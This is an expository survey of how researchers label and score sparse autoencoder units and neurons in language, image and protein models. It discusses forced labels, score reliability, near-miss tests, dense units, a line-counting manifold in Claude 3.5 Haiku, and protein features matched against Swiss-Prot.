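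A person labeled unit 3962 "Words predicting me/myself/I ?", while the machine's label says that it responds to first-person pronouns, actions and adverbs about the passage of time. Grindrod concludes that the unit is active on verbs about passing time that apply to the speaker, and that the person's label misses this. For unit 3663, the machine's label is less accurate than the person's. It describes physical actions involving force or effort, but the strongest examples include "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared". Grindrod suggests that the unit responds to verbs that go with a part of the body, which is closer to the person's label, "Physical/human-body-related verbs".

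The first case is less clear than Grindrod suggests. The person's label describes which words come next, while the machine's mostly describes when the unit is active, so both could be right. According to the machine's label, "myself", "my" and "me" also become more likely when the unit is active, which supports the person's label. The person also added a question mark, and that sort of doubt tends to be lost when someone copies a label into a table.

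Grindrod also questions the assumption that every component has a meaning to describe. Suppose someone prints each English word on its own sheet and cuts the sheets into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and a small stock of them could rebuild a large number of words. The words that use a given column share letter shapes, not meanings. An SAE unit is likewise learned because it helps rebuild activations. A labeler shown only the words that contain a given column, and prompted for an overarching concept, might well find one.

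### What free text makes possible

Free description can still do things that no list of words can. One unit in the toolkit of Jiang and colleagues is labeled "model is stuck in repetitive output loop", which would not appear in a list of the 20,000 most common English words. They used labels like this to search a large collection of texts. For a query about models stuck in loops, an ordinary search by similarity of meaning returned a text that discussed loops, while the search by SAE unit returned a text that repeated itself. The label was specific enough to find the right texts, and it describes a distinction that only recently became worth naming.

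Free-text labels can also include exceptions, such as "starts with S, except 'short'", but a labeler can detect an exception only if the inactive examples it sees happen to include it. If one inactive text in a thousand contains the exception, ten random ones will include it about 1 percent of the time. Choosing inactive examples that nearly fit the label, such as other words starting with S, would work better. The balanced texts that changed "animal" to "mamm" did this. OpenAI also got higher scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own label, checking whether they activated the neuron, and having GPT-4 revise the label. This corrects errors for which GPT-4 can produce a counterexample, so it is less likely to help with an exception as arbitrary as "short".

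Including examples of weaker activity can also improve labels. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples were short and specific but missed much of what a unit responds to. These labels were better at ruling out inactive texts but worse at recognizing weakly active ones. Examples from across the whole range of activity gave labels with wider coverage and higher average scores, but these labels were sometimes too broad to mean much. One published label begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns. PRISM gives separate descriptions instead of fitting everything into one phrase, although its passages come only from the top 1 percent of activity.

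Some units are easier to name by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe a unit in Gemma 2 9B whose activating texts have no simple description. When they increased its activity, the model produced words associated with reputation. One common word describes that effect, whereas describing the inputs would require working out everything the model had computed up to that point. Someone who had seen only the activating texts might have judged the unit unnameable or suspected an alien concept.

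## Scoring a label and knowing what the score misses

Nobody can check 100,000 labels by hand, so researchers use a second language model, the judge, to test them. They give the judge a label and texts that the labeler did not see, then measure how well it predicts where the component is active. The score often determines which labels researchers trust and which components they report as uninterpretable. If a scoring method scores broad, familiar labels too highly, forced labels will pass.

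### How the scores work

The OpenAI researchers who labeled GPT-2's neurons used simulation, in which the judge predicts the component's activity on every token. Paulo and colleagues wanted tests that needed less compute for large SAEs, so they introduced several simpler ones, including the other three in this table.

| Score | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | From the label, predict how active the component is on each token | Correlation between predicted and actual activity |
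| Detection | From the label, decide whether a whole text activates the component | Accuracy or AUROC |
| Fuzzing | From the label, decide whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the component | Accuracy or AUROC |
| Embedding | Turn the label and each text into lists of numbers and compare them, without a judge | AUROC |

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the judge classifies correctly. AUROC is the probability that a random active text ranks above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

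Scoring 100,000 components with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 texts per component costs about $590 by detection and $18,700 by token-by-token simulation. Embedding scores cost about $50. Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. A label that names the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the component can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing scores matched the ratings most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59 and embedding at 0.32. But the raters judged how well a label described one text at a time, on a scale from "not related to the text" to a full description of the active tokens, so a label could be rated highly even if it also fit thousands of other texts that leave the component inactive.

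All four scores concern when a component is active, whereas intervention scoring measures how it affects the model's output. Researchers change the component's activity, let the model write, and measure how much easier the resulting text makes it to guess the label. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, components with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. The component that makes the model write about reputation, for instance, had a detection score of only 0.6.

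### Covering the active texts and excluding the others

A good label has to cover the texts that activate the component and exclude those that don't. Recall measures the first and precision the second:

recall = active texts that fit the label / all active texts

precision = active texts that fit the label / all texts that fit the label

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured precision and recall for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To test precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but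 not in one about Thursday, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate. The correlation between simulation score and F1, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1. The paper explains how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones, which would almost never mention 2001, so the test would usually miss the label's error.

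*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a component that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label "stop" still got a high score. According to the paper, this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their units become rarer and more specific.

Image models have the same problem. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) examined a neuron labeled "central reservation", the strip between opposing directions of traffic on a road. The neuron was active on 95.5 percent of images of central reservations and on 85 percent of other images. Counting only activity above 40 percent of the neuron's maximum reduced the figure for other images to 19.7 percent. Three neurons labeled "skyscraper" were each active on 52 to 70 percent of images without a skyscraper, but all three were active together on only 29 percent of those images and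 on 95 percent of images with one. A label may therefore describe a group of components fairly well even if it describes a single component poorly.

### A label that is right 99 times in 100

Suppose a component is active on 1 text in 10,000, and the labeler writes "legal documents". Every text that activates the component is a legal document, but 2 percent of all texts are legal documents. The component responds to something narrower, such as clauses that limit a seller's liability.

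A typical detection test uses 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones. A judge who applies the label perfectly gets all 50 active texts right. About one of the random texts will be a legal document, which the judge will wrongly classify as active, so the label scores about 99 percent. In 36 percent of such tests (0.98⁵⁰), none of the random texts is a legal document, and the label gets a perfect score.

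In a corpus of a million texts, 20,000 fit the label "legal document." Only 100 texts activate the component, all of them legal documents. The label's precision is 100/20,000, or 0.5 percent, which means that 199 of every 200 legal documents don't activate the component.

To see why the test misses this, let a be the share of texts that activate the component, f the share that fit the label, and r the recall. Then

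precision = ra/f

test accuracy ≈ (r + 1 − f)/2

The component's rarity, a, affects only precision. If the component were ten times rarer, precision would fall to 0.05 percent, but test accuracy would still be about 99 percent.

Fixing this by adding random texts requires many more judgments. For precision to reach even 50 percent, the label can wrongly fit no more than about one inactive text in 10,000. To establish that with 95 percent confidence, the judge would have to classify about 30,000 random inactive texts without a mistake.

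Near misses distinguish good labels from bad ones much better than random texts do. If we replace the 50 random texts with 50 legal documents that don't activate the component, the judge will wrongly accept all of them and score 50 out of 100, the same as guessing. The label "clauses that limit a seller's liability" would score close to 100 on either test, so the gap between the two labels grows from about one point to about fifty.

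A near-miss test consists largely of hard cases, so its score doesn't estimate how often the label is right in ordinary text. "Legal documents" is still useful for finding the component's texts, since it narrows the search to 2 percent of the corpus, but it shouldn't be taken as a description of what the component represents.

### Where the near misses come from

Researchers can have a language model write texts that fit the label, as in the test of the 300 neurons, or use texts that activate a similar component. The second method doesn't depend on words. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each SAE unit's label on up to 50 active texts, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 near misses, which are inactive texts on which a unit with a similar direction is active.

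The choice of inactive texts matters for human-vocabulary bias. Suppose a component is active on only one of two kinds of contract that lawyers have never distinguished. A model asked to write legal documents may not produce both kinds, and even if it does, nobody will know to check for the difference. A neighboring component may be active on exactly the other kind, so its texts would show that the first component's label is too broad. But every short label would then fail. Such a component will tend to get a forced label if the test uses random texts and to remain unnamed if it uses near misses. The share of components that count as nameable therefore depends partly on the inactive texts in the test.

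*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) proposes a score based on this kind of comparison. For a component A, the method finds the components most often active on the same texts. For each neighbor B, it pairs a text that activates only A with a text that activates only B. The judge is given A's label and estimates how likely each text is to activate A. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives A's text the higher probability. With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, this takes about 32 times as much computation as detection.

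McCann proposed it because many components share a label. Experts had labeled a public set of 722 SAE units by hand, using only 235 different labels, and 101 of the units were labeled "plural nouns". For those units, the experts sometimes noted differences that the label left out, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages". Someone who knew only a unit's label would, on average, still have the equivalent of about seven units to choose from.

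This sample probably exaggerates the problem. The 15 most common labels all concern grammar, mainly whether nouns and verbs are singular or plural, so the experts were evidently labeling many units with related functions. The sample also combines two models and many layers. If a unit in an early layer and one in a late layer both respond to plural nouns, giving them the same label is not a mistake. McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of units that share it, which would reduce the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101 even for units that the label describes perfectly. The comparison with neighbors is fairer because it uses texts that distinguish the two components.

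*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the scores themselves by checking whether they fall when a correct label becomes too generic. In one theoretical version, the generic label still fits every active text, but only half the texts it fits are active. For a rare component, the ordinary detection score would barely fall. In the example above, doubling the share of texts that fit the label from 2 to 4 percent halves its precision but lowers the test accuracy only from 99 to 98 percent.

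### Four separate measurements

A single score can't tell a researcher how a label has failed. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore measure four things:

- **Clarity:** As in PRISM's score, a language model writes texts that fit the label. If they activate the component more than random texts do in a share p of all pairs, clarity is |2p − 1|.
- **Responsiveness:** A language model rates existing texts, some of which strongly activate the component, by how clearly they express the label's concept. The researchers drop the unclear cases and apply the same formula.
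- **Purity:** Using the same ratings, this measures whether the component's strongest activity is reserved for texts that express the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** The researchers change the component's activity while the model writes, and measure how much more often the concept appears.

The names of these metrics can mislead. Purity is low if a component also responds to unrelated things, but it can be high for a label that is far too broad. If a component responds only to certain clauses in legal documents, the label "legal documents" would have high purity, because all the texts that strongly activate the component are legal documents. Its clarity would be low, because a model asked to write legal documents would rarely produce those clauses. Puri and colleagues found this pattern in a component for the expression "under someone's belt". Its label was "belt", which had high responsiveness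 and purity but low clarity.

Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE units like this in Gemma 2 2B, whose labels were roughly right but too imprecise to produce texts that activated them. When the number of units rose from about 16,000 to 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. They suspect that the larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes them harder to put into words. We would expect this pattern if the units became more specific faster than their labels did. But "under someone's belt" is an ordinary phrase, so careless labeling can cause the same pattern. Better labeling raised the smaller SAE's average clarity to 0.57, from 0.43 with the published labels.

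The four measurements also show what simulation misses. A language model trained to produce high simulation scores wrote labels for a sample of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The top 10% of neurons by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

A component can respond to several unrelated things and still score well on FADE if its label lists them all. But the scores also depend on the assumptions built into the language model that rates the texts. Puri and colleagues warn that this model might treat a component for a concept in English texts as representing the concept in general, but treat the equivalent component for another language as specific to that language.

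Low clarity is also ambiguous, because the problem may be in the component rather than the label. Feature absorption, for example, can leave an SAE unit inactive on some texts that fit even a good label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by testing the component without a label. A language model reads a component's activating examples and writes similar texts, and the researchers count how often these activate the component. If the new texts look just like the originals but often fail to activate it, a bad label isn't the cause.

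This removes words from the test, but the test still depends on human judgment because people are supposed to be unable to tell the new texts from the originals. If a component tracks a real difference that people don't notice, it will fail on some of the new texts and look defective.

### Scores that change with the draw

Even a well-designed score may not describe a component reliably. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated four tests on SAEs for two language models, each time changing the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the labels. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between components. A share of 1 means every component keeps its score when the test changes, and 0 means the differences between components do not last.

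When only the random draw changed, the value for detection was 0.18 on Pythia 160M and 0.07 on Apertus 8B, and the value for simulation was about zero. The ten highest-scoring components in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as often as expected by chance. These changes in ranking were not visible in the average scores. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, even though individual components changed rank.

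Low values can also arise if the components are all about equally easy to label, since there is then little lasting difference between them. Either way, a researcher who keeps only components that score above some cutoff in a single test is choosing partly at random. Averaging scores over repeated draws would help. By the standard formula for repeated measurements, detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 39 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good.

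Rewording the labels without changing their meaning had little effect on detection, which scored 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing scored only 0.24 and 0.27, although it had agreed best with people's ratings in the earlier comparison. A correctly labeled component could therefore get a low fuzzing score, and drop out of a list, because of how its label is worded.

### What three experts found in one SAE

If the labeler and the judge are both language models, they may make the same mistake, which the score would not show. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds human judgment with a system that helps experts inspect SAE components and trains a simple classifier to extend their decisions to components they haven't seen. Three interpretability researchers used it on all 16,384 units of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B.

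Each component came with 20 activating examples, drawn evenly from four levels of activity, and labels from three language models. Each label had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. The experts first looked for pairs of components that divided one concept arbitrarily. They then decided whether the labels of the remaining components matched the examples and, if not, why. The table shows how many components each expert and the classifier together put in each category.

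| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels capture the shared pattern | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
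| Incoherent splitting | Two components divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By this count, between 45 and 51 percent of the components were well explained, and about 45 percent were noisy. Two of the three experts largely ignored the scores, and the third checked them but never changed a decision because of them.

Scoring components separately can miss problems that appear only when they are compared. Component 13143 was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while component 13256 was active only on "state". Both had accurate labels. An expert who saw them side by side noticed that the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", and marked the pair as incoherent splitting. This looks much like feature absorption, and a detection test with random texts would probably miss it.

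Labels also influenced how one expert read the examples. This expert looked first at the phrases that the three language models agreed on. For component 10361, the shared phrase was "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. Later, the expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the labels had been right. The same expert reversed two other decisions for similar reasons. The other two experts, who usually formed their own idea from the examples first, didn't show this effect. Kim and colleagues recommend that such tools show the evidence before the labels. In all three reversals, the expert accepted labels that had been rejected too early, but reading a label first could also lead someone to accept a forced one.

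To compare the experts with automatic scoring, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 components that at least one expert had personally put in a final category. A rule based only on scores and similarity between components correctly classified 10 percent of the noisy components in this set and classified 58 percent of them as well explained. The experts, with their classifiers, correctly classified 67 to 87 percent of the noisy components, but only 55 to 75 percent of the well-explained ones, compared with 84 percent for the rule. The rule used the system's default cutoffs, which Kim and colleagues had chosen for preliminary screening, so stricter cutoffs might classify fewer noisy components as well explained.

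The totals for all 16,384 components are less certain than they look, because the experts personally gave a final category to only 88, 85 and 106 components and the classifiers decided the rest. Kim and colleagues graded the categories with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, while their classifiers scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 components were harder than average because the system directs experts to ambiguous cases. The classifiers may do better on other components, but nobody has checked.

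One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the components in the reference set separately. The author then read the model's reasons before making the final decision, so the reference set isn't an independent standard either. All three experts agreed that noise was the most common failure, so that finding is better supported than any exact percentage. They disagreed most about whether a label had missed syntax or context.

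"Noisy" here means that an expert saw no pattern in the examples, which doesn't establish that there is none. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that components with several meanings, and components best described by their effect on the output, may need categories of their own. The reputation component could easily have been labeled noisy. So could a component whose pattern was consistent but which the experts had no word for, or one whose pattern would become apparent only after 200 examples. One expert asked for a way to type in new texts and see whether they activated a component, which would help distinguish these cases.

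Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, so researchers should retrain it instead of improving the labels. That follows only if the noisy components really are noise. If some of them represent unfamiliar distinctions, retraining the SAE until the examples look coherent to people may remove some of the network's own concepts, which the search was meant to find.

### Can people recover a machine-written name?

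The experts in DECODE could see the machine's labels while they worked. A stricter test is to hide the label and ask people what the evidence suggests to them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), with a library of 33,732 concepts for training a language model. Another model had tagged millions of passages with short phrases. The researchers clustered the phrases, had a language model name each cluster, and merged near-duplicates.

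For each concept, they listed the words most strongly associated with its passages. They ranked a word w for a concept c by

lift = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word's lift is how many times more common it is in the concept's passages than in the whole collection. A word that makes up 1 percent of the words in those passages and 0.01 percent overall has a lift of 100.

Nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the names the machine had given them. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a recognizable concept. Of the 303 responses, 55 percent were a 4 or 5, 17 percent were a 1 or 2 (meaning the list looked noisy), and the rest were borderline.

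In the second phase, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written each name. Nobody rated a name they had written.

| Name | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Written by the machine | 3.98 |
| Written by other people | 3.50 |
| Another concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject hierarchy | 2.08 |
| A deliberately generic name | 1.62 |

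The low ratings for the wrong names show that people weren't accepting just anything plausible. A machine-written name beat a human one with a probability of 0.62. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the machine wrote its names using 50 to 100 of the original tags, while the people had only the associated words.

The second phase also tests whether people accept the machine's name, which is easier than coming up with it themselves. The most direct test would measure how often the names people wrote in the first phase meant the same as the machine's. The ratings don't measure this, since two names with different meanings can both fit a list of words.

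These results don't transfer directly to SAE components. Every concept in the library began as a cluster of phrases written by a language model, so words for it already existed. The researchers had also discarded about 17,000 of 80,000 clusters because a language model rated their phrases as not coherent enough. A component from a network's activations has passed no such filter. A list of associated words would also lose any pattern that depends on word order.

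The two-phase design would still work for SAE components if people saw activating examples instead of word lists. Near misses from neighboring components could show whether the preferred name was too broad. If a component's examples clearly belonged together but no name could separate them from the near misses, that component would be a much better candidate for a concept without a word than one that had only received a low score.

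## Deciding what an unnamed component is

Researchers usually filter out components with low label scores before investigating what they are. A score can be low because the labeler made a mistake, the test was unreliable, or no short phrase fits the component. The remaining list covers only the part of the network that the labeler managed to name, even though it looks like a description of the whole network.

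### How unnamed components disappear

A search can also exclude unnamed components from the start by retrieving only those that match a wanted label. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write novels, then trained an SAE with 82,944 units on its activations. They worried that a short list of labels would mostly reflect their own expectations, so they had a language model propose labels from 3,600 generated texts. Merging near-duplicates left 1,632 labels. Their prompts excluded labels for formatting and markup.

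A language model then marked the words in each text that expressed a label, and the researchers retrieved the SAE units associated with those words. They renamed each unit based on the examples that activated it, tested how it affected the next word, and inspected its activity word by word. They discarded units that mostly followed formatting, metadata or other meaningless patterns, including some that might have passed the next-word test, and kept six mechanisms.

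This is a reasonable way to look for storytelling mechanisms, which was the researchers' aim. But a unit that matched none of the labels never became a candidate, and the researchers didn't choose which candidates to keep by the size of their effect. They measured how much removing a unit reduced the log-odds of a fitting next word, such as "conflict", over an alternative, such as "peace". For the strongest unit, which supports high-stakes conflict, the average reduction was 0.847, enough to cut the odds by more than half. For a unit linked to secrets and the uncanny, it was 0.018, or less than 2 percent, yet they kept both units. A unit that counted the characters in a line could have had a far larger effect and still have been discarded as formatting.

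Papers also tend to show their clearest cases. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applies SAEs to a model of protein sequences. Its opening illustration includes three components chosen for their close match to known biological concepts, although such concepts label fewer than a fifth of the components it found. Some selection is hard to avoid because readers need examples they can follow. Printing a random sample as well, as Grindrod did with published labels, would show how typical the chosen examples are.

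In *Interpreto*, a paper describing a software library for interpreting language models, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) list three possible sources of an uninterpretable component: "a bad model, a bad concept-space, or a bad interpretation". They add that nobody has a way to determine which one is responsible. All three are failures, and the list leaves out a fourth possibility, that the network draws a real distinction and the method finds it, but people have no word for it.

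### Four readings and their tests

An unnamed component may be noise, a mixture of several things, one piece of a larger structure, or a concept that has no word. No single test can tell these possibilities apart, but researchers can rule some of them out because each would produce a different result.

| Reading | Test | Result that supports the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ablation | Removing the component changes the output no more than removing a random direction of the same size |
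| Mixture | Retraining the SAE with a new seed or more units | The examples divide among several components that have different effects |
| Piece of a larger structure | Joint analysis with neighboring components | The group as a whole follows some quantity or shape |
| Concept without a word | Looking for it in other models | Separately trained models draw the same distinction |

Ablation can miss a component that matters only occasionally. Suppose removing a component raises the prediction error by 1 at line breaks and has no effect anywhere else. If line breaks make up one token in a hundred, the average error rises by only 0.01, which is easy to dismiss. Researchers should therefore look at the effect on different kinds of token separately. A component can also seem useless because another one carries the same information. Ablation can also make an unimportant component look important,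 since removing almost anything can produce activations that the network never normally computes. The comparison with a random direction helps catch this mistake.

Retraining can break up a mixture, but a larger SAE may also split a coherent concept. A split is convincing evidence of a mixture only if ablating each part separately has different effects. A component that never reappears under a new seed may still be an arbitrary slice of a region that belongs to the network, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for many unstable units.

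A piece of something familiar can look stranger than the whole, so it makes sense to examine a component's neighbors before concluding that we have no word for it. The weekday components were easy to name, but the circle they form was easy to overlook. In other structures, the components make no sense until someone puts them together.

Finding a component in several models makes it less likely that the component is an accident. This evidence is weaker if the models learned from the same data. Heap and colleagues showed that even random networks can share structure that comes from the input, so the comparison should include an untrained network. A component found in only one model may still be a real concept, because that model may have learned something the others missed. Comparing models can't establish that no word exists for the component, so people have to study the examples and try to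 find one.

### Dense units that looked like noise

Some SAE units are active on 10 to 50 percent of all tokens, even though the method assumes that each concept is absent from most inputs. These dense units are hard to label from their activating examples, and some researchers have added a penalty to SAE training to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* whether the units come from the SAE's training or from the language model.

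Researchers took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense units from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense units, though it should have had them if SAE training produced them by itself. When the researchers instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary units, the new SAE still had many dense ones. Training an SAE for longer also didn't reduce the number of dense units.

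Many dense units come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This makes sense because an SAE unit can't have negative activity, so a quantity t that can be positive or negative needs two units:

z₁ = max(t, 0)

z₂ = max(−t, 0)

If t is rarely near zero, one of the two components is active on almost every token. A labeler who sees only one component sees half of a scale, with examples ranging from just above the middle to the far end.

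Sun and colleagues worked out what several groups of dense units do. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The paragraph units were unaffected by line breaks that the researchers had inserted only as formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs. In layer 25, near the end of the network, a fifth of the dense units (21) raise or lower the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter.

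One pair of units would have been almost impossible to name from examples, because the tokens that activate them have no obvious pattern and units of this kind tend to promote tokens that were very rare in the training data. They also lie partly in a region of activation space that has almost no direct influence on the next token. Yet ablating the pair made the model more confident, lowering the entropy of its predictions.

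A small example shows how a direction can affect confidence without favoring any word. Suppose that the part of an activation that influences the next word has length 3, and the part that doesn't is perpendicular to it and has length 4, so the whole activation has length 5. Before the final step, the model rescales each activation to a standard length, say 1, which shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the other part, the useful part would have length 1 after rescaling, so the scores of the possible next words would be further apart and the model would be more confident. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, ablating the pair had much less effect on entropy, as this explanation predicts.

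The ordinary word "confidence" describes the pair, but labelers had been looking for its meaning in the wrong place. A different group of dense units is harder to describe because its meaning seems to change from one text to another. In one text, a pair of units in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

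To test this, the researchers strengthened one unit of each pair and had a language model judge which unit's examples the resulting text resembled. For the casino pair, the judge gave no clear answer in 4 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71 percent when they came from other texts. The units may work like "the former" and "the latter", which refer to different things in each passage. A label such as "casinos" would then be wrong nearly everywhere. Sun and colleagues concede that the units could instead represent a general property that nobody has recognized.

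They mainly studied one model and explained fewer than half of the dense units. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. The retraining test is also evidence for a subspace, not for the individual units, since many other sets of directions would span the same subspace. But the result is a good reason not to assume that components in DECODE's "noisy" category, which experts assigned from activating examples, do nothing.

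### An unexpected detector in an image network

Researchers had described unfamiliar components before SAEs became common. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. Nobody had expected a network to contain such neurons. The researchers found them while going through the early layers systematically, so a neuron didn't have to match a label to be noticed.

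The researchers first generated images from random noise to excite each neuron as strongly as possible. All of these images had an area of fine detail next to a smoother one. Real photos that excited the neurons showed the same contrast. Some had a textured object, such as the latticework of a microphone, in front of a blurred background, but one showed the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. Because the neurons also responded to changes in detail where there was no object boundary, "boundary detector" would have been a poor label. In tests with artificial patterns, each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

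The connections between layers provided evidence that didn't depend on anyone's choice of images. The researchers applied a form of non-negative matrix factorization to the weights leading into the detectors and recovered two groups of inputs, one that responds to fine detail and one that responds to coarse detail. Each detector uses the fine-detail group on one side and the coarse-detail group on the other. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help to find boundaries.

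Similar neurons appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. Candidate neurons also appeared in a version of AlexNet trained on photos of places instead of objects. The evidence covers what activates the neurons, how the network builds them, what later layers use them for, and whether other networks have them, and no label score combines all of these.

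The researchers chose a name that describes the neurons in existing technical words. Photographers already call the look of an out-of-focus background "bokeh", so people had noticed part of what the neurons detect. But "bokeh" refers to the blur, not to the change from detail to blur. A labeler choosing from a list of objects and textures would have found no suitable label.

### Ten pieces of a line counter

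Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width. To predict a line break, a language model has to compare the number of characters already in the line with that width, then work out whether the next word fits. It has to do this even though it receives only numbers that stand for tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that by the third line the model predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability.

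In one passage, two units from a dictionary of 10 million, learned with a relative of the SAE, were active on the word "called". One was active when a line had reached about 35 to 55 characters, and the other at about 45 to 65. The words at those positions needn't have anything else in common, so someone looking at one unit's examples would see an arbitrary collection of words unless they thought to count characters.

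The researchers then averaged every unit's activity at each character count. Ten units had smooth, overlapping ranges that became wider at higher counts, and two were usually active at once. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation, and the averages lay along a twisting curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten units alone gave nearly the same curve, so the units are markers along one continuous structure.

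Ablating the six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. When a passage's last line was 42 characters long, replacing the information about that count with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also traced how later parts of the network rotate the curve to compare the current count with the line's width.

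The concept, "number of characters since the last line break", is easy to understand, but the model represents it in an unfamiliar way, as overlapping ranges along a curve. Before the researchers looked at the units, their own expectations had misled them. They had tried to find the mechanism by training simple predictors for quantities they thought the model might track. They made little progress, and later realized they had picked quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the token's position and the line's width.

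Even a predictor for the right quantity, character count, would have missed the shape that the counts form. A linear formula explained 98.5 percent of the variation in character count, which could wrongly suggest that the counts lie along a straight line. Starting from the components therefore improved both the choice of concept and the description of its shape. But a person still had to think of character count before sorting the units by it. Gurnee and colleagues say that this kind of analysis is straightforward for known quantities but difficult for concepts that are hard to express as a number.

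T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same structure in other models. A linear formula explained 79 percent of the variation in character position in Llama 3.1 8B, 85 percent in Qwen3 8B and 87 percent in Gemma 2 9B, but only 36 percent in GPT-2. The models' ability to predict line breaks followed the same pattern. Gemma 2 9B predicted 78 percent correctly, while no GPT-2 model reached 20 percent. This match between structure and ability is correlational, but it is more persuasive evidence than the similar rippled curves in the different models, because Gurnee and colleagues showed that such curves arise whenever many ordered values share a few dimensions.

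T-Tech also compared the activity of individual SAE units with their published labels. One unit in Llama was most active about 62 characters into a line, and other units peaked at positions across almost the whole range. The automatic labels for such units often sounded plausible but did not describe their role in tracking position. These forced labels made the units harder to find than if their labels had been left blank.

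### Protein components missing from the database

For protein models, the labels can come from a database, which makes gaps in them easier to see. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 learned to predict them much as a language model predicts words. Simon and Zou trained SAEs with about 10,000 units on each of ESM-2's six layers, then compared the units with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. Up to 2,548 SAE units in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the original neurons.

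Scoring by amino acid could have left a good component unnamed. One unit was active on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are sections of proteins that cut and rejoin DNA. It was active in all 45 of these domains in the test set and nowhere else. But the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was only 0.011 and its F1 would have been about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the unit was active anywhere in it, which raised both scores to 1.

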